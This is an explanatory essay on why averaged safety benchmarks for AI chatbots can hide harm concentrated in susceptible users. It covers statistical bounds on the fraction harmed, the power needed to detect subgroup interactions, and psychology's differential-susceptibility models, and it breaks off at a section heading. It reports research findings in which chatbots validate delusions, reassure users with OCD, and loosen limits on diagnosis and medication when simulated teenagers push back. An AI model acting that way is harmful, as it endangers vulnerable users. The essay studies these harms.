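# Why average safety evaluations miss harms concentrated in susceptible users

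## How harm can concentrate in a few users

Developers test AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for safety, and most of these tests produce a score, like the percentage of replies that broke a rule. An average safety evaluation gives a model one score, averaged over prompts (the messages that testers send), conversations or users. That score can improve from one version of a model to the next while a small group of people does worse with the new version. Some of these people are susceptible users, whose outcomes change more than most people's in response to a given model behavior. Psychologists have studied such differences in susceptibility for decades, mainly in children, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from that work.

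Warm validation is a useful first example because it is ordinary and people like it. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) defines validation as statements that acknowledge, normalize or affirm a person's feelings or experience, such as "That makes sense" and "That's hard." Suppose three people each tell a chatbot about a worry, and all three get a version of "That sounds hard, and your worry makes sense."

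A validating reply is probably fine for a user who is stressed about a deadline and a difficult boss. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), a feasibility study of a chatbot that helps people rethink stressful situations, found that many participants valued the validation even when the chatbot gave them no new idea. One participant said, "It might have been better if it had challenged me." These are reports of what people liked, which is weaker evidence than a measured drop in stress, but nothing in them suggests harm.

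Another user has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive doubts drive a person to rituals that bring short relief. This user is worried about whether the front door is locked and is asking the chatbot for the fourth time. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) distinguishes this from ordinary support seeking because the person wants to end the uncertainty attached to an intrusive thought. In the standard treatment, patients face the feared situation without the ritual for long enough to learn that the disaster they predicted does not come. Getting an answer too early prevents them from learning this. When relatives keep answering such questions, symptoms often worsen, although relatives, unlike chatbots, eventually get tired and stop. The argument that chatbots have the same effect is based on this comparison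 with relatives. Zaboski and colleagues note that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI weakens the learning that treatment depends on.

The third person is in the early stages of psychosis and has begun to suspect that the neighbors are sending signals. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, point to two habits of thought common in psychosis: reaching conclusions on little evidence, and reading intentions into what other people do. Someone with both habits may well take "your worry makes sense" as confirmation. A friend would probably question the idea at some point, and Augustin and colleagues hypothesize that chatbots let delusions grow by not questioning them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that clinicians consider it inappropriate to validate delusional thoughts.

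### What a safety score averages over

Most benchmarks (standardized tests for comparing models) average over prompts. One example is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its official test consists of 12,000 hidden prompts in twelve hazard categories. Automated evaluators mark each reply as a violation or not, and according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the percentage of violations determines the grade, from Poor to Excellent. A model earns Excellent if fewer than 0.1% of its replies are violations. Version 1.0 covers only single exchanges and leaves out hazards that emerge only in longer contexts or through repeated interaction.

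This calculation doesn't account for who the user is. The evaluators judge only the text of a reply, so "your worry makes sense" passes no matter who reads it. A better evaluator alone would not solve the problem, because one reply marked as harmful to people with OCD would still count as only one of 12,000.

Some developers break their results down further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has separate results for single harmful requests, single benign requests, longer conversations, child safety and mental health. It reports that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and that it rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. Separate results help here because one overall score would have blended the two findings. But most of these categories sort requests rather than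 users, and a fourth question about the front door looks like a benign request.

Averaging over users would account for people, but a small group would still be hard to see. Augustin and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that 0.07% of active users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is more than half a million people. Yet a tester choosing users at random would need about 1,400 to expect to find one of them.

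*Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared safety scores from judges who saw only the exchange with scores from judges who also knew about the user. The judges who knew about the user gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for highly vulnerable users.

### Three routes to concentrated harm

Harm can gather in a few people for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the example above, harm concentrates through **susceptibility**. The chatbot gives everyone the same reply, but the reply affects people differently.

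Harm can also concentrate when a chatbot **behaves differently toward different people**. Even if everyone were equally sensitive, a group that received worse replies would fare worse. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. Without special instructions about teenage users, failures to respect limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in more than 80% of the chatbots when the teenager pushed back on an answer. Teenagers who badly want a diagnosis or a pill may well be more likely to argue, and so to receive less safe replies.

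The change can also be subtler than a broken rule. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed conversations that 110 people had with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over four weeks. The model asked fewer follow-up questions of people who had scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness. Chu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the result for teenagers. Still, each reply in such a conversation may look fine on its own, because the problem is the questions the model did not ask.

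The last way harm can concentrate is through **exposure**. If each conversation does a little damage, a person who has fifty a week accumulates far more than a person who has one, even if the replies and the two people's sensitivity are identical. Distressed people do seem to use chatbots more. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a survey of Chinese university students in which depressive symptoms were associated with more frequent chatbot use and greater dependence. The review also describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. This is some evidence that distressed people seek out chatbots, so a correlation between distress and use does not necessarily mean that the chatbot caused harm.

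*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) scores models by weighting their failures by estimates of how many people use the product, how often they use it, and how common and severe the problem is. For scenarios involving a suicide attempt, the estimated burden of potential harm from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times that from Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. The ratio reflects the size of each product's audience as well as the quality of its replies, and it is based on proxies, not a count of people harmed. The exercise shows that a ranking by failures per prompt can differ greatly from a ranking by harm in the population.

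The routes can reinforce one another, since heavy exposure may itself make a person more susceptible. A designer who tests a change on new users and then releases it to people with thousands of past interactions is assuming that the two groups respond alike. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) argues that this assumption is unjustified.

Studying these routes therefore takes different kinds of evidence. A randomized trial that gives everyone the same chatbot for the same number of weeks can reveal differences in susceptibility if researchers measure the right characteristics beforehand. Records of real use are more informative about exposure and about how the model treated different users. Tests with simulated users (language models instructed to play a person with certain traits) are good at detecting whether a chatbot treats people differently, but they cannot measure susceptibility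 because simulated users have no well-being to harm.

### Three patterns of susceptibility

de Villiers, Lionetti and Pluess (2018), in *Vantage sensitivity*, set out three patterns that psychologists use to describe why people differ in their response to the same surroundings.

Diathesis-stress is the oldest of these patterns. A diathesis is a predisposition, and the stress is whatever triggers it. Bad conditions harm predisposed people more than others, but good conditions do not help them more. According to *The DREAM BIG project as a model for harmonizing early measures*, good conditions can at best bring them close to everyone else.

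In differential susceptibility, the people who lose most from bad conditions also gain most from good ones. An evolutionary argument supports this idea. Some gene variants associated with poor outcomes are very common, and de Villiers and colleagues reason that they would be unlikely to have lasted if they only did harm. The variants may be beneficial when conditions are good.

Vantage sensitivity is the pattern in which some people gain more than others from good conditions and do not lose more from bad ones.

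The table applies the three patterns to a chatbot. The numbers are invented and represent points gained or lost on a well-being scale, relative to neutral model behavior. Other users have the same outcomes in all three patterns, so the table shows them in a single row.

| Users | Poor behavior | Neutral behavior | Good behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Susceptible users, diathesis-stress | −6 | 0 | +2 |
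| Susceptible users, differential susceptibility | −6 | 0 | +6 |
| Susceptible users, vantage sensitivity | −2 | 0 | +6 |

A test that samples only poor behavior cannot distinguish diathesis-stress from differential susceptibility, because susceptible users lose 6 points under both. De Villiers and colleagues describe a similar limit in psychotherapy research, where a trial that compares therapy with no therapy varies only a good condition and so can test vantage sensitivity but neither of the other two patterns. Safety evaluations mostly look for harm, so they could identify the people who lose 6 points without discovering whether those people also had the most to gain. If a developer then locked susceptible users out of a chatbot that behaves well, each would lose 2 points of benefit under diathesis-stress and 6 under differential susceptibility. Which pattern holds in real people is an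 empirical question, and *Interactions between infant characteristics and parenting factors rarely replicate across cohorts* found little support for differential susceptibility.

### A stronger response and a reversed one

In every row of the table, poor behavior lowers the outcome and good behavior raises it. Users differ in how much the model's behavior affects them, but the good behavior is better for all of them, so a developer could choose it for everyone. None of the three patterns, by itself, implies that one behavior helps some people and harms others.

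An update to a model changes many replies at once, however, so it can help some users and harm others even if no single reply does both and users differ only in how strongly they react. Suppose that an update replaces neutral behavior with good behavior in two conversations out of three and with poor behavior in the third, and that the effects are additive. Users who aren't susceptible gain 2 points from each good conversation and lose 2 from the poor one, for a net gain of 2. Under diathesis-stress, susceptible users also gain 2 points from each good conversation but lose 6 from the poor one, for a net loss of 2. Under differential susceptibility, they gain 6 points from each good conversation and lose 6 from the poor one, for a net gain of 6.

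Effect reversal occurs when the same behavior helps one group of users and harms another. For example, validation might be worth +2 to a person with a deadline and −6 to a person with early psychosis, even if both receive the same reply. With 95 users of the first kind and 5 of the second, the average effect is +1.6, so the behavior looks like an improvement even though it harms five users.

Developmental psychologists can often skip this step because they can rank conditions in advance. Harsh parenting, for example, is worse than warm parenting for nearly any child. With a chatbot's replies, the ranking itself is in dispute. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child-safety experts assessed a chatbot's advice that a child should talk to his or her mother. One expert endorsed the advice, and another thought it could be very dangerous in the circumstances. Whether the advice is safe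 depends on the mother, and the reply contains no information about her. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) suggest a reversal closer to the validation case, as a hypothesis to test: an assistant may help one user reflect but encourage another to keep coming back for reassurance.

Some apparent reversals disappear when the behavior is described more precisely. "Warm validation" covers two acts, acknowledging a feeling and agreeing about the facts. The scoring guide in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) separates them, so a reply can earn full marks for emotional validation while staying neutral on what happened. *Fatal deception* describes therapists making the same distinction when they validate a patient's emotions while challenging distorted beliefs. The psychosis case may therefore involve no reversal. Telling someone that the fear must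 be exhausting is plausibly harmless to anyone. Agreeing that the neighbors are sending signals is bad for anyone and much worse for a person with psychosis, so the harm differs only in degree. If so, a single rule of acknowledging the feeling without endorsing the belief would work for all users.

The OCD case is harder to explain away. "You checked the door and it's locked" can be true, kind and useful to most people who ask. If Zaboski and colleagues are right, it harms a person with OCD because of the purpose it serves for them, regardless of its accuracy or tone. This is the best candidate for a real reversal among the three examples, but the direct evidence is thin. Although Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) worry that validation and empathy can amplify illness in vulnerable users, their paper *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*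 reports less concerning chatbot behavior toward simulated users with OCD than toward any other vulnerable group tested. Perhaps chatbots handle such users fairly well, or perhaps conversations of at most ten turns are too short to expose a harm that depends on the user asking again the next day.

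## What statistics can and cannot recover from an average

Suppose a developer updates a chatbot and records whether the following month went well for each user. For 98% of users, the update raises the share of good outcomes from 90% to 92%. The other 2% are susceptible, and their share falls from 90% to 50%. The overall share rises from 90% to 91.16%, an average effect of +1.16 percentage points (0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 40). The update looks safe on average, even though 20,000 of every million users belong to a group whose chance of a good outcome has dropped by 40 points.

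The numbers are hypothetical, but we can use them to work out which facts about harm a developer could learn from data and which would stay hidden no matter how much data the developer collected.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians define the individual effect of a change as the difference between two potential outcomes for the same person, Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome with the change and Y(0) is the outcome without it. If a good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the effect is +1 for a person the change helps, −1 for a person it harms, and 0 for a person whose outcome would be the same either way.

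Once someone has spent a month with the updated chatbot, nobody can find out how that month would have gone with the old one. Giving the same person each version in turn is of limited help, because the first month may have changed the person who starts the second. Chatbot testers can send the same prompt to both versions and read both replies, so they can easily forget that they can't rerun a person's month in the same way.

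A randomized trial assigns the update by chance, so the two arms are alike on average and the difference between their results estimates the average effect. But the trial produces a separate percentage for each arm, and nothing links a person in one arm to a person in the other. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of an online experiment in which half of the users click under the old version and half click under the new one. The data would be the same if the change affected nobody, or if it won over everyone who would not have clicked and lost everyone who would have.

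### Bounds on the fraction harmed

The fraction harmed, H, is the share of people with Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, who would have done well without the change and do badly with it. A trial cannot measure H, but it can limit the values that H could take. Let p₀ be the share of good outcomes without the change and p₁ the share with it. Then

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ H ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The lower bound on H, the fraction harmed, is the net loss in good outcomes. If good outcomes fell by 5 percentage points, at least 5% of people must have lost one, but if they rose or stayed level, it may be that nobody did. The upper bound holds because anyone harmed does well without the change and badly with it, so H cannot exceed either the share of people who do well without it or the share who do badly with it. In the example, p₀ is 90% and p₁ is 91.16%, so the fraction harmed is between 0 and 8.84%.

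Now suppose that the developer knows who is susceptible. Kallus shows that the tightest possible bounds come from applying the same formula inside each group and then averaging over the groups, where E stands for that average:

E[max(0, p₀ − p₁)] ≤ H ≤ E[min(p₀, 1 − p₁)]

Among susceptible users, good outcomes fell from 90% to 50%, so between 40% and 50% of them lost a good outcome. Among other users, the fraction harmed could be anything from 0 to 8%. Weighting by group size puts the fraction of all users harmed between 0.8% (0.02 × 40%) and 8.84% (0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 8%).

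Knowing the group raises the lower bound because the gains of the 98% no longer cancel the losses of the 2%. The upper bound doesn't change because the tighter limit in both groups is the share of people who do badly with the update (8% and 50%, compared with the 90% who do well without it), and averaging that share over the groups gives the overall 8.84%. Splitting people into groups lowers the upper bound only when a different limit is tighter in each group. For instance, if the share of susceptible users with good outcomes had fallen from 40% to 10%, at most 40% of them could have lost a good outcome, even though 90% ended up with a bad one. Knowing the group would then have lowered the upper bound from 9.64% to 8.64%.

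So the update harmed between 8,000 and 88,400 people in a million, and a bigger trial would not narrow that range. According to Kallus, data can determine the exact number only in degenerate cases, in which everyone in a group has the same outcome in at least one arm. Most of the uncertainty concerns users who aren't susceptible, who make up 78,400 of the 88,400 people harmed at the top of the range. Their 2-point gain could mean that the update helped 2% of them and harmed none, or that it helped 10% and harmed 8%.

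*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that subgroup averages capture only the differences in effects that are explained by measured characteristics. Effects also differ between people for unmeasured reasons. A developer can measure more characteristics or make assumptions about the remaining differences. One mild assumption is that, within each group, people who would do well with one version also tend to do well with the other, but this lowers the upper bound only to 7.96%.

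Stronger assumptions give more precise answers, but those answers can be badly wrong. Rank invariance is the assumption that each person would hold the same rank among everyone's outcomes with or without the change. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a study of loans with mandatory repayment schedules, uses it to estimate that around 90% of borrowers gained. If the chatbot developer made this assumption about all users together, they would conclude that the update harmed nobody, when it must have harmed at least 8,000 in a million. The assumption rules out the pattern the developer is looking for, in which susceptible users fall in the ranking when the chatbot changes.

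### The worst-affected 2%

The fraction harmed, H, measures how common harm is. The lower-tail average is the mean effect on the worst-affected people, here the worst-affected 2%. For yes-or-no outcomes, it can be calculated from H and the average effect.

Write A for the average effect as a fraction (0.0116) and α for the share of interest (0.02). Line everyone up from worst affected to best. People whom the update harmed come first, at −1 each, then people it did not affect, at 0, and finally people it helped, at +1. Since A is the share helped minus the share harmed, the share helped is A + H, and the people helped begin at position 1 − A − H in the line. The mean over the first α of the line depends on how far α reaches:

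- If α is no larger than H, it contains only people harmed, and the mean is −1.
- If α goes past H but stops before the people helped, the mean is −H/α.
- If α includes some of the people helped, their number is α − (1 − A − H). Adding their gains to the losses and dividing by α gives 1 − (1 − A)/α.

The correct value is always the largest of the three, so the lower-tail average is

max{−1, −H/α, 1 − (1 − A)/α}

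As a check, setting α to 1 makes the last term equal A, because the worst-affected 100% of people is everyone.

In the example, the last term is far below −1 and never applies. If H is 0.8%, its lowest possible value, the worst-affected 2% consists of 0.8% who lost a good outcome and 1.2% who lost nothing, so their average loss is 40 points. If H is 2% or more, all of the worst-affected 2% lost a good outcome, and their average loss is 100 points.

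| What the developer knows | Average effect | Fraction harmed | Average loss of the worst-affected 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall results only | +1.16 points | 0 to 8.84% | 0 to 100 points |
| Results for susceptible and other users | +1.16 points | 0.8% to 8.84% | 40 to 100 points |

The worst-affected 2% of users are not necessarily the susceptible 2%. The average loss among susceptible users can be calculated exactly, at 40 points, because it is the difference between two observable percentages. The worst-affected 2% could be identified only by knowing every individual effect, and they may include many people who aren't susceptible. A benchmark that reports the worst few percent of its scores describes low-scoring replies, not changes in users' outcomes.

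### A trial with ten susceptible users in each arm

All of this assumes that the developer knows the percentages exactly. Suppose instead that the developer estimates them by recruiting 1,000 people at random and assigning 500 to each version. Each group will contain about ten susceptible users, though it could easily contain five or fifteen by chance. If there are ten in each group and the results match the true rates, nine will do well with the old version and five with the new one. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives this difference a p-value of 0.14, which means that if the update made no difference to these people, a gap at least this unlikely would still occur about one time in seven. Most researchers would not count that as evidence of harm, even though the true rate fell from 90% to 50%.

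A difference between groups in how a change affects them, which statisticians call an interaction, is generally harder to detect than an average effect. Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) works through the arithmetic for two groups of equal size. The average effect is the difference between two halves of the sample. The interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from two quarters of the sample, so its standard error is twice as large. An interaction as large as the average effect therefore needs four times as many people, and an interaction half as large, which the post takes as a reasonable default, needs 16 times as many.

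A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such a study detects one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

Interactions are harder to estimate when the groups are unequal, because most of the noise comes from the smallest group. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, give the variance of an estimated interaction as 4σ²/(p(1 − p)N), where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, N is the sample size and p is the smaller group's share of the sample. The variance of an average effect is 4σ²/N. With two equal groups, detecting an interaction therefore takes four times the sample needed to detect an average effect of the same size, as in Gelman's calculation. If the smaller group is 2% of the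 sample, it takes 51 times as many people, and about 200 times as many if the interaction is half as large as the average effect.

Detecting even a large interaction between equal-sized groups takes a much larger sample than detecting an overall effect. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* describes a breast cancer trial that needs 120 patients in each arm to detect an overall effect. The trial would need 449 in each arm to detect that the treatment works for high-grade tumors and has no effect on low-grade ones.

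The worked example is an exception to the usual rule. Its interaction is 42 points (a gain of 2 against a loss of 40), which is 36 times the average effect. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting the interaction takes about 1,500 randomly chosen people, though the formula is rough at such small counts. The same chance of detecting the average effect takes about 20,000. A trial large enough to establish the reassuring average gain of 1.16 points would therefore include about 200 susceptible users in each arm, and would almost certainly detect the harm to them if someone had recorded who they were. Without that record, the trial would show only the average gain. The large harm in the example also makes the interaction easier to detect. If good outcomes among susceptible users fell only from 90% to 85%, detecting it would take about 35,000 people.

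A trial can be much smaller if it deliberately recruits susceptible users. With half of the places reserved for them, about 100 people would be enough to detect the 42-point interaction. Reichmann and colleagues study this method, called quota sampling, and warn that it may mean turning volunteers away and that it makes the trial's overall result less representative. If 2% of users are susceptible, filling the 50 reserved places also means screening around 2,500 people.

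### Searching for the susceptible group

A developer who doesn't know which users are susceptible might try splitting the results by every characteristic on file. With 20 unrelated characteristics and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold.

A subgroup search can find differences that don't exist. The best-known demonstration comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin cut deaths within a month by 23%, far more than chance would explain. The investigators then split the patients by astrological sign. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, recounts that aspirin appeared useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini (150 deaths with aspirin, 147 without) and appeared to halve deaths among Capricorns. Peto adds that standard subgroup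 analyses are also so insensitive that they may miss real and important differences.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a widely used guideline for reporting trials, warns that finding a significant effect in one subgroup and none in another does not show that the subgroups differ. Researchers have to test the difference itself, using a test of interaction, and many don't. Of 50 trial reports in one survey, 35 included subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those used this test. In another survey, of surgical trials in prominent journals, researchers had thought of 91% of the subgroup analyses only after the fact.

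The usual remedy is to name one subgroup in advance and predict the direction of the difference. Peto accepts this when there are good prior reasons to expect a difference. Otherwise, he recommends giving subgroup results little weight and treating the overall result as the best guide for everyone. This works for aspirin, because it would be strange if a drug that prevents deaths overall did nothing for people born under Libra or Gemini. Applying the same rule to the chatbot would be a mistake, because it would mean assuming that susceptible users gain about as much as everyone else. Obsessive-compulsive disorder and early psychosis are better candidates for subgroups than star signs because someone has described how a chatbot's reassurance or agreement could do damage in each case.

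### Testing for an effect reversal

In the worked example, the same update helps one group and harms another, which is an effect reversal. An ordinary test of interaction cannot establish a reversal, because it could also come out positive if both groups gained and one gained more.

Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published the standard test for a reversal in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that no reversal exists, meaning that the effects in all groups are zero or positive, or that they are all zero or negative. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, explain how it works for two groups. If the estimated effects have the same sign, the test does not detect a reversal. If the signs differ, the test statistic is the smaller of the two squared ratios of effect to standard error. The test then detects a reversal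 at the 5% level only if both estimates are at least 1.645 standard errors from zero.

In the trial of 1,000 people, the evidence of benefit is weaker than the evidence of harm. Other users gain 2 points, only about 1.1 standard errors, so a test for a reversal, which must show both harm to susceptible users and benefit to the rest, would usually fail even if the harm were beyond doubt. Failing to demonstrate a reversal is therefore weak evidence of safety. An 80% chance of demonstrating one would take about 5,200 people, nearly all of them needed to show that the majority gained. A developer who only wants to know whether the update is dangerous for susceptible users can test for that harm directly.

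Reversals are hard to prove. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports that Gail and Simon's test gave a p-value of 0.0877 on the data in their own paper, which is not significant at the 5% level. A newer test gives 0.0403 on the same data, so whether the reversal is significant at that level depends on the test used.

A claim that an effect is absent in one group is even harder to support. Hudson and Shojaie show that a test for this can never succeed, because no finite amount of data can establish that an effect is exactly zero. They suggest testing instead whether the effect is many times larger in one group than in the other. The diathesis-stress model faces the same problem, because it claims in part that susceptible people gain no more than others from good conditions. A study can show that any extra gain is small, but not that it is zero.

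### Should unobservable harm guide decisions?

Some statisticians doubt that the fraction harmed should influence decisions. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two kinds of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a person does worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a person receives a treatment that worsens the expected outcome for people with the same known characteristics. The fraction harmed measures counterfactual harm, while the 40-point drop among susceptible users is interventionist harm.

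Defenders of the counterfactual idea often appeal to "first, do no harm", which they take to mean that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. They conclude that a decision rule should give harms more weight than benefits. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that a policy built on such a rule will in general let more people die, because it gives up saving some patients to avoid killing others. They also object that no patient could ever learn whether they were among those harmed, so nobody could check the policy against what happened. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, go further and call the approach "dangerously misguided".

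Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl gave an example meant to show that only counterfactual reasoning catches certain harms. In a trial, a hypothetical treatment cuts deaths among men by 28 percentage points. By combining the trial with records of men who chose whether to take the treatment, Mueller and Pearl could deduce that 21% of all the men would die with it but live without it. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud point out that the records also reveal which option each man would choose. The treatment raises deaths by 70 percentage points among men who would decline it, so an ordinary comparison of averages within that group also finds the harm. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, in general, the data imply that some counterfactual harm occurred if and only if they also imply a worse average outcome in some identifiable group.

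The same is true in the worked example. If the developer has only overall results, the lower bound on the fraction harmed is zero and the average effect is positive, so neither approach detects harm. Both approaches detect it once the developer knows which users are susceptible. For detecting harm, measuring the right characteristic therefore matters much more than settling the dispute between the two approaches.

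*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) describes a player who can switch from a revolver with one bullet in six chambers to one with a bullet in seven. Switching is obviously better because it lowers the chance of death. If the two guns are independent, there is a 6 in 42 chance that switching saves the player and a 5 in 42 chance that it kills a player who would have survived with the first gun. Under a rule that counts harms double, the player should therefore not switch.

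Gelman and Mikhaeil attribute the problem to treating luck as a trait of the player. They contrast the guns with two snakebite antidotes, one that fails in the one-sixth of people who carry a certain gene and another that fails in the one-seventh who carry a different gene. The probabilities are the same, but switching antidotes sacrifices particular people, so reluctance to switch is easier to understand. For cases like the guns, they propose calculating each person's chance of survival under each option before comparing the options.

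The number of people the chatbot update harms depends on whether outcomes are luck or fixed in advance. If they are luck, and everyone in a group has the same chances, then every susceptible user loses 40 percentage points of probability, every other user gains 2, and the share of people worse off is exactly 2%. If each person's outcome is fixed in advance, the share is between 0.8% and 8.84%. Real users probably fall in between. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, and people's circumstances vary from week to week, but a tendency to read agreement as confirmation of a delusion is hardly luck. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a compromise between Pearl's and Dawid's positions that keeps counterfactuals but drops the assumption that every outcome is fixed in advance.

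Counting how many people are helped and harmed can also give circular results when there are more than two options. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a tuberculosis example in which strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones, and yet weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients compared with no treatment. This is possible because the counts ignore how much each patient gains or loses. The same problem could affect chatbots, since developers tend to compare each version with the one before. Each of several updates could help more people than it harms while the latest version leaves most users worse off than the first.

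Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend weighing harms more heavily than benefits. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they range over everything that could have happened to a person instead of only what did. They also reuse the roulette numbers in a bail example. Cash bail keeps 86% of defendants from being rearrested, and release keeps 83%, but cash bail causes some arrests that would not otherwise have occurred. A judge might reasonably care more about the harms of state coercion than about its benefits.

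This answers the charge of incoherence, at least for preferences of that kind, but it does not supply the missing data. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a trial can evaluate only a restricted class of these rules, which excludes a rule that simply counts each harm double. Such a rule would favor the chatbot update only if the update harmed fewer than 1.16% of users, and even a developer who knew exactly who was susceptible could not tell whether it did.

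## What psychology has found about susceptible people

A developer who wants to detect concentrated harm has to decide in advance which user characteristics to record. Developmental psychologists face the same choice when they study which children respond most to a harsh home or a good nursery. They have clear theories and statistical tests for telling the theories apart, but several of their proposed markers of susceptibility have performed poorly in larger studies.

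### From vulnerable children to responsive ones

Early researchers looked for children who had both a risky trait and a bad environment. *For Better and For Worse* (Belsky, Bakermans-Kranenburg and van IJzendoorn, 2007) describes some typical results. Among four-month-old boys, only very irritable ones with coercive and rejecting mothers still had trouble regulating their emotions and behavior five months later. Young men were most likely to be antisocial if they had been maltreated as children and carried a particular variant of the MAOA gene. Both results fit the diathesis-stress model, in which a bad environment does the most damage to people with a predisposition.

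However, these studies usually measured the environment from bad to not bad, and the child from serious problems to no problems. Such measures could not distinguish a child who would have flourished in an unusually good home from any other child without problems.

In 1997 the psychologist Jay Belsky proposed that some of the children whom researchers called vulnerable were more responsive in general, to good experiences as well as bad ones. Zhang and Belsky (2020) explain the evolutionary argument in *Three phases of Gene × Environment interaction research*. A child who is strongly shaped by early experience will do well if the adult world resembles the childhood one, but will be badly prepared if it does not. A child who is hardly shaped by experience avoids that risk but also misses the benefit. Because ancestral parents could not know which kind would do better, natural selection may have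 favored having children of both kinds as a hedge.

The argument explains why differences in susceptibility might persist, but it doesn't show that they exist or identify the trait that marks a susceptible child. It also concerns reproduction rather than well-being. Zhang and Belsky acknowledge that people in modern studies rarely face starvation, epidemics or war, so the studies may cover only part of the range of environments in which these differences evolved.

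Some findings fit the proposal. Belsky and colleagues describe a study in which toddlers who were fearful at 15 months were the most likely to cheat in a game at 38 months if their fathers relied on forceful discipline, but followed the rules best if their care was supportive. However, according to *Infant temperament, early-childhood parenting, and early-adolescent development*, a difficult temperament in infancy looks like a vulnerability in some studies and like general responsiveness in others, even when the same investigators ran both.

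### Where two lines cross

Psychologists usually compare the theories with a regression that includes an interaction term. Let Y be the outcome (higher is better), let E be the quality of the environment, and let S be 1 for susceptible people and 0 for everyone else. Then

Y = b₀ + b₁E + b₂S + b₃ES

Setting S to 0 and then to 1 gives one straight line for each group:

- Others: Y = b₀ + b₁E
- Susceptible people: Y = (b₀ + b₂) + (b₁ + b₃)E

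The coefficient b₃ is the extra steepness of the susceptible group's line. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves a gap of b₂ + b₃E, which is zero when

E = −b₂/b₃

Where the two lines cross distinguishes the theories. If they cross near the middle of the range of environments, susceptible people do worse than others in bad environments and better in good ones, as differential susceptibility predicts. If they cross at or beyond the good end, susceptible people do worse almost everywhere and at best do equally well, as diathesis-stress predicts. A crossing at or beyond the bad end indicates vantage sensitivity.

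An effect reverses only if the slopes b₁ and b₁ + b₃ have opposite signs. Crossing lines alone don't show a reversal, because both can slope upward, in which case a better environment helps everyone. Belsky and colleagues call a reversal a contrastive effect and treat it as a separate pattern. Their example is harsh discipline, which in one study had positive effects on African American children and negative effects on White children.

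The crossing point also depends on how well off each group ends up, whereas a developer mostly needs to know how much each group gains or loses. Suppose that depressed users have lower well-being than other users however the chatbot behaves, but gain twice as much from each improvement in its behavior. The two groups' lines never cross within the range of chatbot behavior, so a researcher would label the pattern diathesis-stress. A reader of that label might wrongly conclude that depressed users have little extra to gain, even though their line is twice as steep.

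The choice of trait can determine which theory a study supports. Zhang and Belsky point out that the crossing point moves outward as b₂ grows relative to b₃. A gene chosen because it already predicts depression has a large b₂, so researchers who use one are more likely to find a diathesis-stress pattern. A developer who sorted users by psychiatric diagnosis would also be more likely to find this pattern, since a diagnosis predicts poor well-being with or without a chatbot.

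### Testing for the crossing point

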